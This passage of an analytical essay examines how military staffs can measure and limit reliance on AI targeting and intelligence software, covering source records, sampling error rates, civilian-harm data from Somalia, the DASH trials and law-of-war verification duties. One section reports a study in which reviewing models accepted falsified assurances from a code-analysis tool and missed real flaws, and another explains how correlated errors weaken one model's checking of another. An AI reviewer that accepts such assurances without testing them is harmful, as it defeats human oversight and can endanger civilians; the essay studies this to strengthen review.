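ICD 203 also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including the age of the information and the possibility of deception. They must separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and say where a judgment has changed. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes ICD 203, and ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers to it for questions of analytic bias. But ICD 203 governs analytic products, and a staff may not think of a symbol on a targeting map as one.

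American agencies are still working out how to cite machine output. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports on a newer standard for citing and describing public and commercial data, and the standard mentions the growing usefulness of AI. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* lists open questions, such as how to source AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it.

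For a commander, a useful record can be short. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and probability | Launcher at this spot at 06:10, 90% |
| Newest evidence | Drone film, today, 06:10 |
| Last time a person confirmed the site's use | 14 months ago |
| Entries that support the claim | 5 |
| Separate origins | 2: the drone film and one informant |
| Processing | Detector version 4, automatic fusion, written summary |
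| Evidence | Links to the film frame and the informant's report |

The claim needs a time because the probability applies to that moment. If half of all launchers move within six hours, a 90 percent chance that this one is there at 06:10 falls to 45 percent by 12:10. The record also needs separate dates for the newest picture and the last time a person confirmed the site's use. Otherwise, a new picture could make an old identification look current, as could have happened with the school at Minab.

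To count origins, software or an analyst traces each entry back to the sensor or person that first supplied the information. Four of the five entries here come from the film, so they count as one origin, and the informant's tip is the other. Counting two origins may still overstate the evidence if the drone flew there because of the tip and the analyst interpreted the film with the tip in mind.

A record like this lets readers spot old evidence, repeated reports and claims that cite no evidence. Readers can also catch a misstated source, but only if they open the links, because a language model can cite a genuine report for a claim it does not support. Software can search the records of all 5,000 items for old dates or single origins in moments, which no staff could do by hand.

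The source record does not reveal some other errors. Footage of an enemy decoy can be recent and have a working link. An informant who lies still counts as a separate source, and if two agencies unknowingly pay the same informant, he will count as two. A report that the summary left out will not appear among its sources. Even a complete record does not show whether the inference drawn from it is right.

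A detector can also create its own supporting evidence. Hughes and colleagues warn of a loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects, then assigns higher confidence to its next predictions because the new data has the same bias. If a detector's flags decide where drones fly, the staff will soon have many separate, recent films of the flagged villages and few of other villages. Each film would count as a genuine origin. The staff would need a record of which places had not been searched to notice the problem.

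### Whether a second model's agreement means much

A staff that lacks analysts to check a model's answers may ask a second model to do it. Suppose each model is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81 percent of cases and both are wrong in 1 percent, so when they agree, their answer has a 98.8 percent chance of being right (0.81/0.82). If the second model repeats 60 percent of the first one's errors, both are right in 86 percent of cases and both are wrong in 6 percent, so an agreed answer has only a 93.5 percent chance of being right (0.86/0.92). The table gives the results for 1,000 questions.

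| Second model | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Disagree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 810 | 10 | 180 | 98.8% |
| Repeats 60% of the first model's errors | 860 | 60 | 80 | 93.5% |
| Repeats all of them | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

Models that share errors agree more often, so the less useful second model will seem more reassuring. Checking disagreements still helps. In the middle row, analysts who examined only the 80 disagreements would find 40 of the first model's 100 errors, far more than they would find in 80 items picked at random, but they would miss the other 60. If the models' errors were independent, analysts would have to examine 180 disagreements but would find 90 of the 100 errors.

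Language models share errors, though how many depends on the pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap substantially more when both models are accurate, come from the same developer or share an underlying architecture. An army that chose the two most accurate models available could therefore get two that often make the same errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. On a test of graduate-level science questions, this share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 across four pairs of models. In the invented example above, it would be 0.43 if the second model repeated 60 percent of the first one's errors, and 0.05 if their errors were independent. The comparison is rough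 because the science questions have more than two possible answers, and four pairs are too few to show what is typical. But the choice of second model can clearly make a large difference, and a staff can measure the overlap in errors on old cases before it relies on one.

Forecasts resemble questions about enemy intent more closely, and the models' errors on them overlapped heavily. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

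If *n* forecasters are equally good and their errors have an average correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of a single forecaster's. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, that is 85 percent, which makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Some of the models' correlation may come from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, rather than from similarity between the models. The human figures also come from other research, so the gap could be smaller if people and models answered the same questions. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones may not be more independent if models share more errors as they improve.

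Models in a headquarters would also draw on the same data, so they could all agree on a wrong answer, as human reviewers can when they all consult the same incorrect database entry.

### When the reviewing model sees the tool's answer

A reviewing model can also lose its independence by reading the output it is supposed to check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this by giving language models code functions with a security flaw, along with repaired versions, and asking which were safe. Some models also received notes from a program that analyzes code without running it. The researchers falsified some of these notes, either reporting a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The study covered 916 pairs of functions and 11 model configurations from four companies.

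The models could have tested every note against the code, but they mostly tested the alarms. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check that was said to be missing and find it. In a replication on seven more models, false assurances again influenced verdicts more than false alarms did. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

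If reviewing models treat notes in a targeting system as they treated the notes on code, they would question a warning such as "possible school" and accept an assurance such as "no civilians seen in the last 24 hours." Both responses could make a strike on a school more likely. Nobody has tested this on targeting data. A model may also have less chance of catching a false assurance about a village than one about code, because it can read the code but may never receive the film behind the claim about the village.

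Instructing the models to be more skeptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new data. They had more success when the model checked each note against the code in a separate step and was shown which notes had failed before it gave a verdict. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, without lowering it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

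A staff could organize machine review the same way. The reviewing model would first receive the film and the original reports, without the label or the first model's summary. It would then check the assurances one by one against that evidence. If the evidence for an assurance was missing, the item would go to the commander with "not verified" in place of the assurance.

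## Choosing what to check and measuring the error rate

Even with machine review, a staff has more items than its people can examine. They can check the items where a mistake would do the most harm, or a random sample that shows how often the system is wrong. They need to do some of both, because they would learn little about the other items by checking only the high-stakes ones, and a random sample would consist mostly of items that hardly matter.

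### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the item is wrong, *h* the harm if someone acts on the wrong item, *s* the chance that the check finds the error, and *c* the cost of checking, including the cost of delay. The staff should check when

*p* × *h* × *s* > *c*

Suppose software doing a routine vehicle count finds 42 trucks at a depot, and the staff will use the number to estimate how much fuel the enemy can move. Assume there is a 20 percent chance that the count is badly off, and that a bad count would lead to an hour of rework. Counting by hand takes 20 minutes and would find 90 percent of such errors. The check would save an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 60, or about 11 minutes of rework, which is less time than it takes, so the staff should use the count without checking it.

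Now suppose the software labels a building in a town as a weapons store, with only a 2 percent chance of being wrong. Looking at a recent picture and a public map takes 20 minutes and would reveal 60 percent of errors. Nobody can express civilian deaths in minutes, but the staff can calculate how bad an error would have to be to justify the check. Dividing 20 minutes by 0.02 × 0.6 gives 1,667 minutes, so the check is worthwhile if an error would be worse than losing about 28 hours of an analyst's time. Bombing a building full of civilians plainly would be, so the staff should check the label even though it is ten times less likely to be wrong than the truck count.

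Delay does little harm when the target is a building, but it can lead to deaths when the target moves. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a supposed launcher is a farm truck, and that striking the truck would kill five civilians. A 20-minute check that finds 80 percent of such mistakes would save 0.4 lives on average. If a real launcher has a 20 percent chance of leaving in that time and would then kill three people, the delay would cause 0.54 deaths on average. A five-minute check might find only half of the mistakes, but the launcher would have only a 5 percent chance of leaving. It would save 0.25 lives and cause 0.14 deaths, so the commander should order the shorter check.

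A staff will usually have to guess these inputs. Rough guesses are often enough to rank items, because the harm from one mistake can be a thousand times the harm from another, while the time needed to check varies much less. If more items pass the test than the staff has time to check, it should start with those where a minute of checking prevents the most harm. Law or orders may require some checks regardless of the ranking.

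The chance that a check will find an error deserves as much attention as the other factors. An analyst who compares a target with the same outdated database entry that produced it has no chance of finding the error, so the check is worthless whatever the stakes.

### Why the system's own score is not enough

A staff can most easily estimate each item's chance of error from the software's confidence score, then check the lowest-scoring items. Scores are often badly calibrated, but even accurate ones would mislead a staff that used nothing else. Suppose the software accurately scores 100 of 1,000 items at 60 percent and the other 900 at 95 percent. There are 40 errors among the low-scoring items and 45 among the high-scoring ones. A staff that checks only the low-scoring items will miss more than half of the errors, and all the missed errors will be in items that a commander is more likely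 to act on.

A score also tends to cover only one of the claims in an item. For example, it may cover whether a picture shows a large building but not whether the building is still a barracks. A convincing decoy will score highly too.

The staff can improve its estimate by looking at the dates and origins in the item's source record, any change in the weather and any conflicting report. If analysts record these facts for every item they check, they will learn which facts predict errors.

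### What a random sample can show

To estimate the error rate among the remaining items, the staff picks some at random and checks them fully. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Suppose analysts check 60 items and find no errors. The chance of that result is 5 percent when the error rate is 4.9 percent, so the staff can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 5 percent. Among 5,000 items, nearly 250 could still be wrong.

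| Random checks with no errors | Error rate could still be | Wrong items among 5,000 | Analyst-hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 695 | 7 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 244 | 20 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 50 | 100 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 25 | 199 |

An officer can approximate the second column by dividing 3 by the number of clean checks. Halving the bound takes about twice as many checks, so demonstrating a very low error rate takes a lot of them. The estimate is also uncertain when a staff does find errors. If 3 of 60 checks find an error, the estimated rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent.

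The figures in the table hold only if every check finds any error present. If analysts catch only 60 percent of errors, then after 60 clean checks the error rate could still be as high as about 8 percent, or 400 wrong items. Staff could check far more items by looking at each one quickly, but the resulting error rate would look reassuring while covering only the errors visible at a glance.

The sample has to be random. Analysts who pick their own sample may choose items that are easy to open. The sample should also exclude items that the staff checked because they looked suspicious, since these are probably wrong more often than the rest and would make the system look worse than it is.

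### Separate and fresh samples

A single sample drawn from all the items can miss a serious problem in a small group of them. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 items are vehicles in open desert, 1 percent of them wrong, and 500 are buildings in towns, 20 percent of them wrong. The overall error rate is 2.9 percent, which sounds tolerable. A random sample of 60 would contain about six buildings and would have a 30 percent chance of including none of the wrong ones. If the staff drew all 60 from the buildings, they would expect to find about 12 errors.

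The staff should therefore draw a separate sample for each type of item and each kind of place. Eight groups of 60 would take 480 checks, which is a full day's work for the 20 analysts in the earlier time budget and would leave them no time to check the most dangerous items. The staff may have to combine groups whose errors do little harm and keep separate samples for items that could lead to a strike.

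Old results also lose their value when conditions change. If analysts have checked ten items a day for a month without finding an error, their 300 clean checks support an upper bound of 1 percent on the error rate only if the software has stayed the same. If the developers installed a new version three days ago, only the last 30 checks apply to it, and its error rate could be as high as 9.5 percent.

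### Test items with known answers

Random checks of flagged items do not measure how many objects the detector missed. The countryside detector described earlier left 9,320 objects unflagged, and 10 of them were military. If analysts examined 60 of the unflagged objects at random, they would have only a 6 percent chance of finding a military one.

Staff can directly measure how many objects a detector misses if they already know what is there. An army unit can park its own vehicles under netting, fly a drone over them and count how many the detector finds. Staff can also run the software on old footage of objects that later evidence identified.

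A similar test works on the people who review the output. Airport security agencies use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then shows the screener whether he caught them. A headquarters could put 50 wrong items into its reviewers' queue in a week. If the reviewers caught 30, their catch rate would be about 60 percent. If they also caught 60 real errors that week, there were probably about 100 in total, so about 40 got through.

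That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and reviewers may learn to recognize the examiners' style. Frequent tests can also keep reviewers more alert than usual, which improves safety but makes the result a poor guide to weeks with fewer tests. The examiners have to withdraw every planted item before anyone can act on it.

A bank of old cases has its own bias, because it contains only cases that somebody solved. It cannot include a decoy that the enemy has not yet used. A language model may do well on a famous case because its training data included accounts of what happened.

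Such tests are least suited to questions about enemy intent. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers often turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one so they can score it. A staff could easily do the same. If the commander wanted to know what the enemy hoped to achieve, the staff might instead test whether the software predicted that a division would move by Friday.

### Why operations provide poor feedback

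Commanders may not be able to learn the error rate from combat, because specialists who assess the damage after a strike may establish only that the weapon hit and destroyed the target. A collapsed building can look the same from above whether it held a headquarters or several families.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the October 2019 American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers driving home from work. The AI correctly detected a vehicle and the attack hit it, so a record of detections and hits would count two successes regardless of who was inside. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of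 harm and never released the results of a second review.

Rejected items provide even less feedback. If an analyst dismisses a flagged truck and nobody looks at it again, he never learns whether it was a launcher. The record of results then contains only the items people accepted, so it cannot show how many correct warnings they rejected.

The evidence used to assess an attack may also have the same faults as the evidence used to choose the target. If netting made a farm truck look like a launcher in a drone's video, video of the wreck from the same camera may not reveal the mistake. If an outdated database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, an assessor who relies on it will record that the attack destroyed a barracks.

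Reports of civilian deaths can provide a more independent test, but official reviews may reject or delay them. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* describes how US Africa Command (AFRICOM) handled reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died in southern Somalia in November 2025. The command confirmed it had carried out strikes in the area but said the evidence did not show that the strikes had probably caused the deaths. It did not say whether it had interviewed victims or other witnesses. A UN-led monitoring network recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area but could not establish which forces caused each one.

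A command can reasonably require that a claim be more likely true than false before assigning responsibility, but using the same standard to count cases can badly distort the total. If each of ten strikes had a 40 percent chance of having killed civilians, about four of them probably did, but a command that applied the standard to each strike separately would record none.

Official feedback can also arrive too late to correct the software. Two U.S. strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, but the report in which the Pentagon accepted responsibility did not become public until August 2026, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

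The staff can learn nothing about AI from a confirmed death if nobody recorded whether AI helped select the target. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in February 2024, during a night of 85 American strikes. The military acknowledged that a strike had probably killed him. An official had said that algorithms helped choose targets for the operation, but the military later said it could not tell whether AI was used in that strike.

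### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article tries to get around these gaps. The Intercept, an American news site, published it in November 2026 with Airwars, a British group that collects local reports of civilian harm. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), cites Manson's finding that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. It compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the article's figures, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

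| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher average accounts for the other 19 deaths.

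The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), though the samples are small. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Other changes happened around the same time. The Nation's *Death From Above* describes how the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities early in 2017. Commanders could then attack people they considered members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, without showing that each one threatened the United States. The strikes also needed less vetting by other agencies. The new rules came about eight months before Maven, so they covered only part of the earlier period but all of the later one. The rules alone could have led to more strikes and more harm in the later period. Shabibi himself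 cites this change, along with approval of strikes at lower levels of command and greater use of contractors.

A separate investigation of Airwars data, reported in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorizing strikes and to how much harm commanders may accept. It found especially high losses in strikes at night or in the early morning, so a fair comparison would also have to account for the time of day.

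The analysis's death counts also probably include weaker allegations. It counts at least 104 civilian deaths in just four years, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 since 2007 from incidents where Airwars considered the reporting fair or US forces had confirmed the harm. The weaker allegations may be true, but the comparison would be more convincing if the analysis also gave the result for the better-supported cases alone.

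The analysis therefore cannot show that AI caused the increase, and Shabibi does not claim it does. He says outsiders cannot assemble enough cases to settle the question because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia, is fair given these figures. But harm might have risen even more without Maven, so the figures don't show that AI failed to reduce it.

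Bot Mutiny found no Pentagon response in the article. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but did not address the Somali figures. AFRICOM said in 2019 that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. AFRICOM later revised its findings in several cases, and Airwars lists five deaths that US forces have confirmed since 2007.

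Repeating the comparison for current operations would be harder. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty assessments in spring 2025. The command had counted at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the start of December, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). If its records show which targets came from software, the military could do the study itself by comparing strikes with and without AI under the same rules, in the same area and at the same time of day.

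### What the Air Force's 97 percent measured

Supporters of military AI can cite results from the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which the US Air Force held in Las Vegas in September 2025. The Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), reports that 97 percent of the best system's recommendations were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of people's. The systems took less than a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes.

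The task was to produce courses of action (plans such as how to move aircraft to another base or which tankers and escorts a bomber would need) in a simulated battle. Seven teams, six of them from industry, built tools for American, Canadian and British operators to test. Henley does not say who judged the plans, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force, which ran the trial, also evaluated them. Neither account gives the judging criteria or says whether the judges knew which plans came from machines.

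Comparing the best machine with typical human performance also favors the machines. If seven tools are each right 90 percent of the time and each produce 30 plans, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will get 29 or more right by luck alone, a score of 97 percent or better. Breaking Defense reports only that "at least one" algorithm made fewer errors than the humans, not how the others did.

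The number of plans matters for the same reason. A score of 97 percent could mean 32 valid plans out of 33, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 84 percent. If it meant 291 out of 300, the true rate would probably be at least 94 percent. If trained operators produced invalid plans more than half the time, the standard may have been very strict, or the operators may have lacked tools and colleagues they normally have.

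The results were less flattering in DASH 2, an earlier trial in the series. Software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but the software's plans were not always viable. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The later DASH 3 trial was a limited test of whether developers had fixed that kind of mistake, because the simulation could not fully include weather and the organizers had to add its effects by hand.

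Even if 97 percent of solutions were truly valid, people would still have a lot to check because AI systems produce them so quickly. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two systems in the 2025 trials produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. If 3 percent were invalid, a person would have to find about 180 bad solutions, and checking each one for a minute would take about 100 hours.

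For intelligence users, the test's main limitation is that a plan can be valid even when the facts behind it are wrong. DASH 3 tested whether software could combine fuel, time, routes and risk into a workable plan, not whether a building on the map was really a barracks. A plan to strike a school could still have enough fuel, suitable weapons and a safe route. The result is encouraging evidence about planning software, but commanders should not assume the 97 percent applies to detections or target proposals.

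### How error rates should change reliance

Measuring errors improves decisions only if the commander acts on the results. She should decide before the fighting at what error rate she will order more checking and at what rate she will suspend the system. Benk and Sokol cite research on why people adopt such rules in advance. One reason is to reduce the burden of a hard choice when it arises. A rule also helps staff resist the temptation to explain away bad results when superiors are asking for more targets.

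In an invented example, a commander accepts a 5 percent error rate for one type of item in one area. Each week, analysts check 60 randomly chosen items of this type. If they find no more than one error, the staff continues as before. If they find two to six, an analyst examines the evidence behind every such item before anyone acts on it, and the staff draws another sample at once. If they find seven or more, the commander suspends use of these items for anything except deciding where to look. The table shows how often each result would occur.

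| True error rate | 0 or 1 error (continue) | 2 to 6 errors (check more) | 7 or more errors (suspend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 12% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 19% | 78% | 3% |
| 10% | 1% | 59% | 39% |
| 20% | Under 1% | 3% | 97% |

A system with twice the acceptable error rate would avoid suspension in about six weeks out of ten. But it would almost never return to normal use, because the staff would find enough errors to keep checking every item. Even a very good system would sometimes trigger extra work. A commander who cannot spare staff for that work could raise the limits, but more bad items would then get through.

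The right limits on error rates depend on how much harm the errors would cause. A staff might tolerate errors in a fifth of its vehicle counts if those errors would do little harm. The limits also depend on what would replace the software. If the software is wrong 8 percent of the time and tired analysts are wrong 12 percent, suspending it would produce more errors. The staff therefore has to sample its analysts' work in the same way, which armies may be less comfortable doing.

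Some events should change how far a commander relies on the AI even before the staff has checked a new sample. After a software update, a change of season or a new enemy decoy, the staff should check more closely until it has new results. After a strike on a mislabeled building, it should find out why the label was wrong and search for every other item with the same weakness, such as an equally old database entry. The commander should require more evidence to restore reliance than to reduce it, because a single sample without errors after a repair may be luck.

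No sample of a practical size can justify skipping the individual check on a building that a missile is about to hit. Even if 299 checks find no errors, the error rate could still be 1 percent. At about 340 strikes a day, the average in the first month of the Iran war, that rate would mean three or four strikes on the wrong target every day.

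## Rules and limits that reliance requires

The law of war requires effort from the people who plan and approve attacks, but it sets no acceptable error rate or minimum time per target. Lawyers disagree about how much of that effort those people can delegate to software or to others.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. The treaty binds the states that ratified it, including Britain and most other NATO members but not the United States or Israel. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which arises from states' general practice and also binds states outside the treaty.

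The duty applies to the commander who approves a strike and the officers who plan it. It does not clearly apply to the company that supplied the software, because the company neither plans the strike nor decides on it. A state is still responsible for its own agencies, including one that keeps a target database.

"Feasible" means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf reads this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or enemy targets that escape. A state can therefore argue that an extra check is too burdensome, though most rules of war, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, don't allow that argument.

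The error rate therefore affects what the law requires. Suppose a change to the software would halve its false identifications but delay its use by a month. If 200 of every 1,000 people it marks are civilians, the change would prevent 100 mistakes. If only 10 are, it would prevent 5. The law might require the delay in the first case but not in the second. A commander who has never measured the error rate can't tell which case she is in. Wolf lists measuring it as the first precaution with such software.

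Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where a choice can put civilians at risk, including deciding to use software instead of people, choosing the features it looks for, setting the score that makes someone a target, and finding that person before the attack. The last stage is easy to overlook. +972 Magazine reported that Israel used a second program, "Where's Daddy?", to alert operators when a man marked by Lavender reached his home. If each program is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81 percent of the time. Reviewers who checked only the first program's list would miss the second program's mistakes.

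The treaty also requires attackers to presume that a house, school or place of worship is civilian if it is unclear whether the enemy is using it for military purposes. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual, as revised in 2023, likewise requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A single label on a screen can defeat this protection by hiding any doubt from the person who has to apply the presumption.

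### Whether relying on a tested system counts as verification

The law has never required a commander to inspect every target personally. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It said a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. A tested detector and a competent staff could both be part of such a system. The committee added that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases.

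Other authorities support this view. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wolf writes that Israel and others argue that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets as they would without AI.

The argument against relying on a system's record is that the duty concerns the specific target about to be hit. A good record gives the commander reason to expect the next label to be right. But if she has an hour to spare and a public map would show whether a building is a school, checking the map is feasible, and the system's record does not excuse her from doing so.

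Reliance can also mean that nobody carries out the duty to verify a target. The tribunal's committee advised against investigating the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. That is fair to leaders who had no reason to doubt the information. But if every officer may rely on the one before, the law could excuse a whole chain of people who never verified the target.

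The most defensible position is that relying on an AI system can count toward verification if the staff has measured the system's errors in current conditions and has no easy independent check left to make. This standard would require more checking for a barracks that has been in a database for years than for a launcher that has just fired. A government could reasonably argue for a looser standard, because "feasible" leaves a lot to the commander's judgment.

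A shortage of time is a weaker excuse for a commander who created it. Suppose 20 analysts each have two eight-hour shifts to review 1,000 targets. They can spend about 19 minutes on each target, or 29 if the attack starts a day later and each analyst works one more shift. If Wolf is right that the duty covers early choices, it plausibly covers the choice of when to attack and how many targets to hit on the first day.

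### Rules for weapons and for decision support

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. It clearly covers a missile that selects its own target, but mostly does not cover mapping software that recommends a building to an officer who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile. The directive might cover software that identifies targets when that software is part of a weapon system.

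Kahn reads the phrase about human judgment as covering the full range of military AI and defends its flexibility. She thinks a human in the loop gives a false sense of security and that armed forces can do more good through testing, doctrine and training. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft calls the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole. Both have a point. A fixed rule would suit some systems badly, such as an aircraft that flies more safely when the pilot lets go of the stick. But the flexible wording would also let an officer who approves a target in four seconds claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

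Directive 3000.09 is also only department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. Pentagon policy has moved toward speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for an "AI-first" force described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not fully behave as intended). The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026).

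International rules have a similar gap. Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, also sees a need to consider how these systems fit into global policy talks.

The 2023 political declaration covers military AI in general. Its clause on automation bias urges states to train the people who use or approve the use of AI so that they understand its limits and can make judgments suited to the context. But the declaration is not legally binding, and the clause leaves each state to decide what the training contains and whether it works. Kahn and colleagues report that a May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons includes measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias "as much as possible". Separate UN discussions on other military uses of AI were still informal in June 2026,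 when Human Rights Watch published *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) as a briefing for them.

NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles include human responsibility, traceability and reliability. The principle on bias covers AI applications and their data, but does not clearly address an officer's tendency to follow a machine. Wolf also points out that targeting procedures such as NATO's joint doctrine don't separate deciding that someone belongs to an armed group from confirming that the person at a certain spot is that individual. Soldiers who meet someone face to face usually need only one of those steps, but both are needed when software selects people from data and then tracks them.

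British policy goes further on decision support. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive, *Dependable AI in Defence*, covers the ministry's AI more widely and makes named senior officers accountable for its responsible use, so a commander has someone to ask about testing. Neither NATO's principles nor the British policies specify how many targets one reviewer can properly examine in a day.

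### The bills in Congress and the September hearing

US senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them. For each bill, the table gives a provision relevant to reliance and a weakness in that provision.

| Bill | Provision | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons, Reed) | Groups AI capabilities by the human judgment needed to limit risks to life | Focuses on autonomous weapons |
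| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | Operators assess whether outputs comply with the law; tests include realistic numbers of civilians | Sets no time for the assessment |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | AI used for force may not have a higher error rate than trained people | Total errors can still rise |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Uncertain or anomalous outputs get extra human review | Misses confident mistakes |
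| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Training and design must help operators understand a system | Does not say how to show that training works |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly, Cotton) | The Pentagon studies AI's effect on skills and performance | Sets no limits on use in the meantime |

Senator Slotkin's standard is sensible, but it doesn't account for the number of targets. If people and software are both wrong 3 percent of the time, the software meets the standard. At that error rate, a force that goes from 10 targets a day to 300 will make 63 mistakes a week instead of about two.

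Just Security finds that none of the bills settles how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. The bills also give little guidance on where in the process human judgment matters most. A reviewer could meet many of their requirements by approving the final output without looking at the data or assumptions behind it.

On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill's AI provisions largely follow the proposal by Coons and Reed. The provisions stress human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites a committee summary that also lists prohibited uses and a central repository for incident reports. According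 to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kelly added a provision that would write Directive 3000.09 into law. This would make the directive harder for the Pentagon to weaken but would not by itself extend it to decision support.

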